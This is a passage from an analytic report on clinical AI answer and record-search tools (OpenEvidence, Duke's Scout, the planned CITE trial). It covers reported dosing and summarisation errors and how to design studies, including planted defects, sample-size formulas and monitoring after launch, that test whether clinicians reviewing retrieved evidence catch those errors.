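Satisfaction surveys don't show whether clinicians check the sources either. In *DR. INFO at the Point of Care*, Corga da Silva, Romano and colleagues (2026) followed 29 physicians and medical students in Portugal who used a cited-answer assistant for five working days. Participants rated it 4.27 out of 5 for saving time and 4.16 for helping with decisions. The forms had no question about whether they had opened a source, and the pilot did not measure the accuracy of the answers. Participants may have saved some of the time by not reading sources. At least one author is affiliated with the company behind the assistant, and 13 of the 29 participants never completed the final evaluation.

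### Medication errors that pharmacists found

A few errors in OpenEvidence's answers are known because researchers looked for them. *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool*, a September 2026 news release from the University of Wisconsin–Madison School of Pharmacy, describes work by Jessica Bergsbaken and colleagues. The tool made mistakes in its dosing recommendations for a heart drug, including a dangerously high dose. When asked about managing a miscarriage, it summarised research that did not apply.

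These were test questions, not incidents from patient care. WHSLA's *Article of Interest* (2026), a health librarians' blog that announced the paper in June, explains that the team ran specific questions about drug treatment and examined the answers and how the tool summarised its sources. The blog describes errors in those summaries as a largely overlooked problem. The method is good for showing what kinds of error occur, but it can't give an error rate for ordinary use because the researchers' questions were not a random sample of what clinicians ask.

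The errors differ in whether evidence review would expose them.

| Error | Where it could arise | Would a check of the retrieved evidence expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Research that did not apply to the miscarriage question | The search returned it, or the model failed to set it aside | Probably, if the reviewer can see which patients and treatments the research covered |
| A source summarised wrongly | The model's reading of the source | No. Someone has to compare the answer with the source |
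| Too high a dose of a heart drug | Either the search or the reading | Only if the right dosing rule was missing or a wrong one was present |

The miscarriage case involved indirect evidence, which is the problem evidence review is best suited to catch. A reviewer who sees the study's title and population before the system generates an answer has a fair chance of noticing that the study concerns a different situation.

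Whether a review of the retrieved evidence would catch the dosing error depends on what caused it. If the search returned a label with the correct dose and the model confused a total daily dose with a single dose, a reviewer could reasonably approve the label and the patient would still be at risk. If the search returned only the dose for a different condition, a reviewer whose list of required items included "dose for this indication" would see that it was missing.

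Bergsbaken advises using AI tools alongside other resources. For doses, this seems better than either kind of review alone. A pharmacist who checks the drug's official label will catch a wrong dose whatever caused it, including a gap in the search. This works less well for questions like the one about miscarriage, which no single reference answers.

### A record-search platform at Duke

OpenEvidence mainly searches published literature. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examines Scout, which instead searches one patient's record and cites the note or result behind each claim. Scout does not recommend treatment. The researchers belong to the Duke University institute that built and runs Scout.

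Between September 2025 and early August 2026, 2,635 users gave Scout 80,465 tasks involving 37,002 patient records. Most tasks (92.5%) were for direct patient care, and the most common request was for a summary (40.4%). Use jumped in July 2026, when Duke opened Scout to 8,306 accounts across its hospitals. Clinicians first had to take a course that averaged about 11 minutes. The physicians in the Lahore trial had 20 hours of training and still followed flawed advice, so the course alone can't be much of a safeguard.

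When a user selects a citation, Scout opens an "evidence card" with the original note or data point. The card comes with the finished answer, so it supports answer review. The main text of the paper does not report how often users opened these cards.

Most of the verification data predate the wide release. In an earlier randomised trial, Scout reduced task time by 37.6%, and its answers scored better for completeness than the comparison. A manual review of 187 of its claims found none that were invented, but if those claims were a random sample, the true rate of invention could still be as high as 1.6%. A claim can also cite a real note but misrepresent it.

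Duke's staff found two defects during testing, one in search and one in reading. In May 2026 they discovered that Scout's evidence retrieval could fail partway through, after the software had already checked that evidence existed. Scout could then, in principle, write an answer without any evidence. They moved the check to just before the answer and added tests to confirm that Scout never answers from an empty set. This check is a small automatic form of evidence review that detects an empty set but not one that lacks an important note.

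The other defect also involved doses. In April 2026, clinicians testing a discharge-summary task found that the model sometimes misread doses described in prose and added them up wrongly. The output looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how doctors write such notes could spot the error. The retrieved notes were correct, so approving them in advance would not have prevented it. Duke instructed the model to copy medication details word for word and not to calculate doses, first in that task and later for all users.

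Yeh and colleagues say that no affected output from the task reached a patient's chart. But several hundred people were already using Scout for other tasks, and the general safeguard was not in place until June, so the same mistake could have occurred unnoticed in some of the answers they received.

Between May and July 2026, Duke replaced Scout's all-time search option with a two-year window because of cost. Searching a patient's whole history cost a median of $1.51 per task, compared with $0.13 for the past 30 days, and users had chosen the all-time option for 31.7% of tasks in May. Users can still search further back by entering dates themselves. If they don't, the window can exclude old but important facts, as MedPlan's limit of 20 notes can.

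### Who is responsible for checking

Duke requires more checking as more people use a prompt. A clinician may save a prompt for her own use without further approval, but must validate the output every time. Before she can share it with up to about five people, a local team must find it accurate, complete and relevant more than 85% of the time in at least five patient cases. Sharing it with up to about 20 people requires at least 30 evaluated runs. Wider release requires central approval and continuing automatic audits.

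The first threshold is low. With five cases, "more than 85%" requires success in all five, but a prompt that works for only 70% of patients would still pass about one time in six. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently validated the thresholds.

By August, users had saved 752 prompts, and two had gone through approval for the whole health system. Saved prompts accounted for 19% of tasks. In most of the remaining tasks, the clinician who typed the request was probably the only person to check the answer, which is also how most people use OpenEvidence. The system logs each use of a saved prompt with its answer and citations, so Duke can trace the affected users when someone finds a defect.

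### Why heavy use does not show that checking works

OpenEvidence (2026) treats use as proof of quality, arguing in its July press release that physicians "do not return to tools that fail them". In the JAMA data, about 90% of the clinicians who were active in one month of 2026 did return the next, up from roughly 70% in early 2024. The argument has some force for failures that users can see, such as slow or useless answers, but a doctor who never discovers that a dose was wrong has no reason to stop using the tool. *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026), a column in the Italian newspaper Avvenire, objects that the company's founder speaks of use and trust as if they were the same.

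A query doesn't show how much the doctor relied on the answer either. Mint describes one physician who used OpenEvidence to confirm that a suspected spinal fracture needed a CT scan, and another who used it to find out whether a patient's dangerously low potassium was a normal side effect of a drug. The first seems to have had an answer in mind already, while the second may have depended on the tool. The log would record one query for each, but not whether either doctor then called a colleague or changed the treatment.

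Error reports have the opposite weakness. They describe real failures in detail, but we can't calculate an error rate from them without knowing how many answers someone checked. Avvenire, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenEvidence received more than 42 million questions in a single month. At that volume, the Wisconsin findings are compatible with about 4,200 answers a month containing a dangerous dose (one in 10,000) or with about four (one in ten million).

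Duke's data have a related gap because Yeh and colleagues could not assemble a complete series of incidents. Even a complete series would include only the incidents somebody noticed. If clinicians notice about one error in six, as in the study of junior clinicians that Ashoo describes, and report half of those, 1,000 errors would produce about 80 reports. A hospital that taught its staff to check sources properly might see reports rise while harmful errors fell. Missing evidence is probably the most under-reported problem, because the user has no faulty sentence to point to.

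In a May 2026 survey of 100 early Scout users, some said that Scout had found information they had missed when reading the chart themselves. This is self-report from people who had chosen to try the tool early, but it is a reminder that a doctor's unaided search is not a perfect standard.

Veeva's *openevidence safety and comparative efficacy of four llms in clinical practice*, a registry entry, describes a study that goes beyond usage to assess clinical decisions. Cambridge Health Alliance, a public health system near Boston, gave trainee doctors access to OpenEvidence, which it otherwise blocks. Syfrah (2025), which carries the same registration, lists among the main outcomes a score out of 10 for the clinical appropriateness of the decisions the trainees based on its output. This score could show whether the decisions were sound, but researchers would also have to record which sources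 each doctor opened to learn whether checking them improved the decisions.

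## How to test whether a review process works

Usage counts and incident reports can't show how many errors reviewers miss, so a test needs either errors the researchers already know about or experts who look for errors independently. CITE, the planned trial of software that audits finished AI care plans, will take the second approach with real patients.

### The CITE trial

The trial will take place in primary care for patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. According to UCSF, the researchers expect 240 patients and will assign them at random, in equal numbers, to three arms: a clinician without AI, an AI care plan with safety guardrails, and an AI care plan with guardrails and CITE's audit. CITE compares the plan with a fixed collection of full-text evidence and flags five kinds of hazard:

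- a drug that the patient's diagnosis or laboratory results rule out
- a drug that conflicts with an allergy
- a high-risk medicine that has dropped out of the plan
- a missing treatment that guidelines recommend for a current diagnosis
- a number, such as a dose, that the evidence refutes.

Each flag comes with a word-for-word quotation and a citation, and the clinician decides what to do about it.

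One main outcome is how accurately CITE flags hazards. Clinicians who don't know which arm a patient was in will judge the hazards, and the researchers will calculate CITE's sensitivity (the share of real hazards it flags) and specificity (the share of hazard-free items it doesn't flag). The other main outcome is alert burden, along with how often clinicians accept the flags.

The trial is planned to start in September 2026 and finish in September 2027, according to Waymark's *CITE* (2026), a copy of the registry entry from July. In mid-August, DataLookout's *Waymark Clinical Trial Pipeline* (2026) still listed it as not yet recruiting, and there are no results. Waymark works with clinics that treat Medicaid patients. It sponsors the trial, and the lead scientist, Sanjay Basu, works for both Waymark and UCSF, so the blinded judgments are an important safeguard.

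The trial is too small to show that CITE reduces hazards, because hazards of this kind are uncommon. Suppose 5% of plans in the guardrail arm still contained a hazard after the clinician's review, and CITE halved that to 2.5%. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 900 patients per arm, and the researchers expect 80. They will report the hazard rate in each arm, but similar rates would not show that CITE is useless.

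UCSF's entry presents both main outcomes as measurable with 240 patients. This seems right for alert burden, but the sensitivity estimate could be very rough because it depends only on the plans that contain a hazard. If the adjudicators found hazards in 8 of 80 plans and CITE had flagged 6 of those 8, its sensitivity would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 41% to 93%.

### The earlier trial with 30 flags per encounter

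The researchers have a good reason to count alerts. An earlier trial tested a general set of fixed rules that raised about 30 or more flags per encounter, and it found no clear difference between the arms. At ten seconds each, 30 flags would take five minutes of an appointment. UCSF's entry describes the flags as uninformative but gives no other figures, so it isn't clear whether most were wrong or clinicians stopped reading them.

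The earlier trial may be the one in Waymark's *ANCHOR Validation Trial in High-Risk Multidisciplinary Care*, which has the same sponsor, the same number of patients and a library of 3,206 rules. But CITE's entry doesn't name the earlier trial, and the dates fit poorly. The entry is dated 22 July and describes the earlier trial as complete, but ANCHOR was due to start on 15 May 2026 and enrol patients for 12 weeks, so it would still have been enrolling.

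ANCHOR's method of blinding is worth copying, whatever the study's results. Three physicians score only the supervising physician's final decision, which has the same format in every arm, so what they see doesn't reveal whether an AI contributed.

Much larger trials can also fail to show whether patients do better. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a tool that comments on clinicians' notes during consultations at 16 Kenyan clinics. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of 4,693 patients with the tool and 2.0% of 4,654 without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Simulations after the trial suggested that detecting a modest difference in rare events,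 such as deaths and hospital admissions, would take more than 100,000 patients. A hospital testing a review step therefore needs to measure something closer to the review itself.

### Planting defects in retrieved evidence

CITE audits finished plans, so its results will be of little use for judging clinicians who review evidence beforehand. To test those clinicians, researchers need retrieved sets with known faults, and planting the faults is the most direct way to get them. They could take retrieved sets for past cases, have specialists confirm that each set contains every required item, and then make a copy of each with one fault.

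| Defect | How to plant it | What counts as catching it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing item | Remove every passage that supports the item and let the next-ranked passages move up | The reviewer names the item or asks for a search for it |
| Outdated source | Replace the current guideline with an earlier edition | She excludes it or asks for the current edition |
| Indirect evidence | Replace a trial in similar patients with one that excluded them | She marks the difference |
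| Contradiction | Add a current source that disagrees | She flags the conflict |
| Wrong patient or date | Swap in another patient's result, or an old one, with its true name and date | She rejects the extract |

Small details can reveal a planted defect. If most sets have ten passages and one has nine, a reviewer may guess that something is missing, so lower-ranked passages have to move up to fill the gap.

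The last column keeps a reviewer from scoring well by rejecting every set. Software can similarly reach a high sensitivity by flagging most of its input. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested software that looks for medical hazards in text messages from Medicaid patients. One workflow caught 93.9% of the hazards, but it flagged 878 of every 1,000 messages, and only about 83 of every 1,000 contained a hazard.

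Each reviewer should see only one version of a set, with about half the reviewers seeing each version. In *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking*, readers of chest X-rays received correct AI advice on 18 cases and incorrect advice on six. The incorrect advice was always on the same six cases, so the researchers could not fully separate its effect from the difficulty of those images. Using two versions of every set avoids this problem.

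Another option is to test the process with invented evidence. *Detecting Citation Veneer in Guideline-Grounded Clinical and Public Health Large Language Model* uses 30 fictional guideline passages and 120 questions, each with one correct answer and one sentence that supports it. The researchers could control every error exactly, but they used scripted answers to test an auditing method, not human reviewers. Fictional guidelines would suit a test of citation checking better than a test of evidence review, because a reviewer needs medical knowledge to notice that a fact is missing.

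Researchers also have to choose how many sets to make defective. In Basu and colleagues' study, 66% of the scenarios physicians wrote for comparison contained a hazard, but 8% of the real messages did. A rate that high would make reviewers more watchful than usual, so making 20% of the sets defective, without telling reviewers the percentage, seems a reasonable compromise.

Planted defects are probably more clear-cut than natural ones, so a good test would also include some unaltered search results. A librarian would first search separately for anything missing from those results.

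### A worked example with 1,000 sets

Suppose clinicians review 1,000 retrieved sets, of which 20% are inadequate. The clinicians have a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer accepts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate sets | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Adequate sets | 80 | 720 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Suppose reviewers check 1,000 sets of retrieved evidence, 200 of which are inadequate. They catch 120 of the inadequate sets, miss the other 80 and wrongly reject 80 good ones. Review therefore cuts the share of inadequate sets reaching the model from 20% to 10% (80 of the 800 accepted sets).

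At three minutes each, the reviews take 50 hours, or 25 minutes per defective set caught. If searching again for each of the 200 rejected sets took five minutes, the total would be nearly 67 hours, or 33 minutes per defective set caught. That time could be well spent if the defect would have led to a dangerous dose of an anticoagulant, but might not be if it was a missing passage about diet.

The review time needed to catch each inadequate set also depends heavily on how common such sets are. If only 5% of the sets were inadequate, the same reviewers would catch 30 of them, spending an average of 100 minutes of review time per catch. They would also reject 95 good sets, so about three-quarters of their rejections would be mistakes. A hospital with a good search system may therefore gain little from reviewing every case, even if its reviewers are skilled.

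### Why approval and satisfaction are poor outcomes

The reviewers in this example approve 80% of the sets. Someone who approved 80% at random would have the same approval rate but catch only about 40 of the 200 inadequate sets, so the approval rate is a poor measure of whether the review works. Overall accuracy is hardly better. The reviewers judge 84% of the sets correctly, while someone who approved every set would judge 80% correctly.

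The rate at which clinicians accept alerts is just as hard to interpret. In the Kenyan trial, experts examined 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious alert, and rated its advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases and partly in 57%, but the experts considered the clinicians' decisions to follow or disregard it justified in only 28%. CITE's acceptance rate will be much more informative if the researchers report it separately for correct and incorrect flags.

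Satisfaction can stay the same when quality changes. Patients in both arms of the Kenyan trial gave the same median rating, 4 out of 5, although experts judged the notes and treatment plans better in the arm with the tool. In the study of physicians' own treatment dilemmas, satisfaction was no lower when most of the references were invented. A hospital should still ask clinicians to rate a review step, because they will avoid one they hate. But a high rating could just mean that the step is quick.

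### Comparing evidence review with answer review

Catching a defect in the retrieved evidence doesn't guarantee a better plan. A second search may also fail, or the model may already have been able to supply the missing fact without retrieval. Researchers therefore need to compare the finished plans from four arms: no review, evidence review, answer review and both. They would need to use past or simulated cases, because treating patients from plans that nobody had read would be unsafe.

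For most hospitals, the useful comparison is between answer review alone and evidence review and answer review together, because someone has to read the plan in any case. It would also show whether clinicians read a plan less carefully once they have approved the evidence behind it, in which case adding evidence review could catch few additional errors.

The arm with both reviews could also perform better simply because clinicians spend longer on each case. To test this, researchers could give the same total time to another group, which reviews only the answer. Clinicians who spend six minutes reviewing the plan might do as well as those who spend three minutes on the evidence and three on the plan.

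A count of errors in care plans has to include omissions. In *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults*, ten clinicians each reviewed 80 encounters without knowing whether the listed diagnoses and orders came from one of two models or from the treating clinicians. They marked every item they disagreed with and added any that were missing, and the main outcome was the total number of marked and added items. For care plans, the panel should also count serious errors separately, so that several trivial errors don't outweigh one dangerous dose.

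Comparing two plans for the same patient makes a study more efficient because it removes differences between patients. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used this approach at two clinics in Nigeria. Health workers wrote a care plan for each patient and could then revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinics assessed the plans without knowing which had the model's help.

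The same idea would work well for evidence review. For each case, the system could write one plan from the original retrieved set and another from the set the clinician corrected. Any consistent difference between the plans would come from the clinician's changes. Because a model can write different plans from the same input, researchers should generate several plans from each set.

### How many sets and how many clinicians

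Suppose a hospital wants to know whether a new screen raises reviewers' sensitivity from 60% to 75%. The number of defective sets needed in each arm is

*n* = [1.96 √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + 0.84 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ is 0.60, *p*₂ is 0.75 and *p̄* is their average, 0.675. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5% test. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The result is

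(1.298 + 0.549)² / 0.0225 ≈ 152

Only defective sets count towards the 152, so if 20% of the sets are defective, each arm needs 760 sets, or 38 hours of reviewing. Basu and colleagues also planned their study around the number of hazards they needed, roughly 150, and it took 2,000 messages to get 165.

Making half the sets defective would cut the total to 304 per arm, but only 152 of those would be adequate. Detecting a fall in specificity from 90% to 85% takes about 690 adequate sets per arm. A small study with many defective sets could therefore miss that a new screen makes reviewers reject 15% of adequate sets instead of 10%.

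The formula also assumes that every decision is independent. In practice, a careful clinician catches more defects than a hurried one, so ten decisions by one person carry less information than one decision each by ten people. To allow for this, researchers multiply the number of sets by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of defective sets each clinician reviews, and *ρ* measures how similar one clinician's decisions are to each other, from 0 (no more alike than decisions by different clinicians) to 1 (identical). If *ρ* is 0.05 and each clinician reviews 10 defective sets, the design effect is 1.45, and each arm needs about 220 defective sets and 22 clinicians. If each reviews 40 at the same *ρ*, the design effect is 2.95, and each arm needs about 450 defective sets and 12 clinicians. Recruiting more clinicians is therefore usually better than giving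 each one more to read. A pilot study should estimate *ρ*, because 0.05 is only an assumption.

Having each clinician work in every arm would be more efficient, but what she learns in one arm could affect her work in the next. A clinician who has practised listing required items can't easily stop when she moves to the arm without a list. Agweyu and colleagues faced a similar problem, so they assigned clinicians, not patients, to use the tool or work without it. Even so, a software error briefly gave some clinicians in the comparison group access to the tool.

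### When the experts disagree

Researchers who plant a defect know what they changed, but someone still has to decide whether the change makes the evidence set inadequate. Basu and colleagues had three physicians label each message independently, took the majority view and sent any remaining disputes to a senior physician. The three agreed well on whether a hazard was present (Fleiss' kappa was 0.82). In other studies, two experts settle disagreements by discussion. Discussion can correct an oversight, but the less senior expert may defer to the other's rank, so researchers should keep each expert's first judgment.

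Panel members are likely to agree more if the questions are narrow, since Kim and colleagues' graders agreed more about whether a text contained a given fact than about whether a claim was true. The panel could list the required items from the case alone, before it sees the retrieved set, and then check whether the set contains each one. The panel should include a pharmacist for questions about doses and exclude anyone who built the system.

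Some disagreements have no right answer. The European and US labels give different apixaban doses for the woman with weak kidneys, and a vote by three doctors would not resolve the difference. The panel should record the item as disputed, and reviewers should get credit for noticing the conflict, whichever dose they prefer. When the panel can't agree whether the set is adequate, researchers could report results with and without those cases.

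Mistakes by the panel also make reviewers look worse than they are. In the 1,000-set example, suppose the panel wrongly labeled 40 of the 800 adequate sets as inadequate. A perfect reviewer would accept those 40 and reject the 200 truly inadequate sets, so her measured sensitivity would be 200/240, or 83%. Before counting an apparent error against a reviewer, researchers should have a second panel assess the set without knowing the reviewer's decision.

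### Monitoring after launch

A test before launch covers one version of the search software, one library and one group of reviewers. Only three of the 157 studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed included real-world deployment or monitoring after launch. Their suggestions for the period after launch include repeated audits of retrieval, a record of software versions, thresholds for action and a way to return to an earlier version. They also warn that monitoring can find problems that nobody fixes.

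A hospital could keep a fixed set of cases, each with a list of items the search should retrieve, and run the search on them after every update. This would quickly show whether an update had stopped the system from retrieving a dosing rule, and it would need no clinician time unless the results had changed.

Checking the reviewers takes more work. Experts could re-examine a random sample of 100 accepted sets each month. If the reviewers perform as they do in the worked example, the experts should find about ten inadequate sets. A result near 20 would suggest that the reviewers were catching almost nothing, assuming the search had not got worse. But a result of ten in a single month is compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 17%, so smaller changes would only be detectable over several months.

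The hospital could also occasionally place a planted set in the normal queue, much as airport security systems insert fake weapons into X-ray images. The case must be invented, and the software should identify it as a test as soon as the reviewer has decided, so that no false information enters a real patient's record. Clinicians should know that the programme exists. These tests take some of their time, but they are one of the few ways to measure sensitivity under ordinary workload.

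Software can help with the audit if people check its judgments. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (2026), Collaco, Wood and colleagues had a language model judge 1,285 replies that an AI assistant gave to patients before and after surgery. Physicians considered 357 of the replies incorrect. The model flagged 372 replies, including 322 of the incorrect ones. Physicians who read only the flagged replies would have found 90% of the incorrect ones by reading 29% of all the replies, but they would have missed the other 35 incorrect replies.

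The judging model could use its own library as well as the passages the assistant had retrieved, which might help it detect information missing from those passages. But it assessed finished replies, so a hospital would need to test it again on sets of retrieved passages.

Review times are easy to log and can give an early warning. If the median falls from three minutes to 20 seconds, reviewers may have stopped reading, or they may have become quicker at familiar cases. Planted sets can help the hospital tell which has happened. Before launch, the hospital should set the sensitivity below which it will suspend the system.
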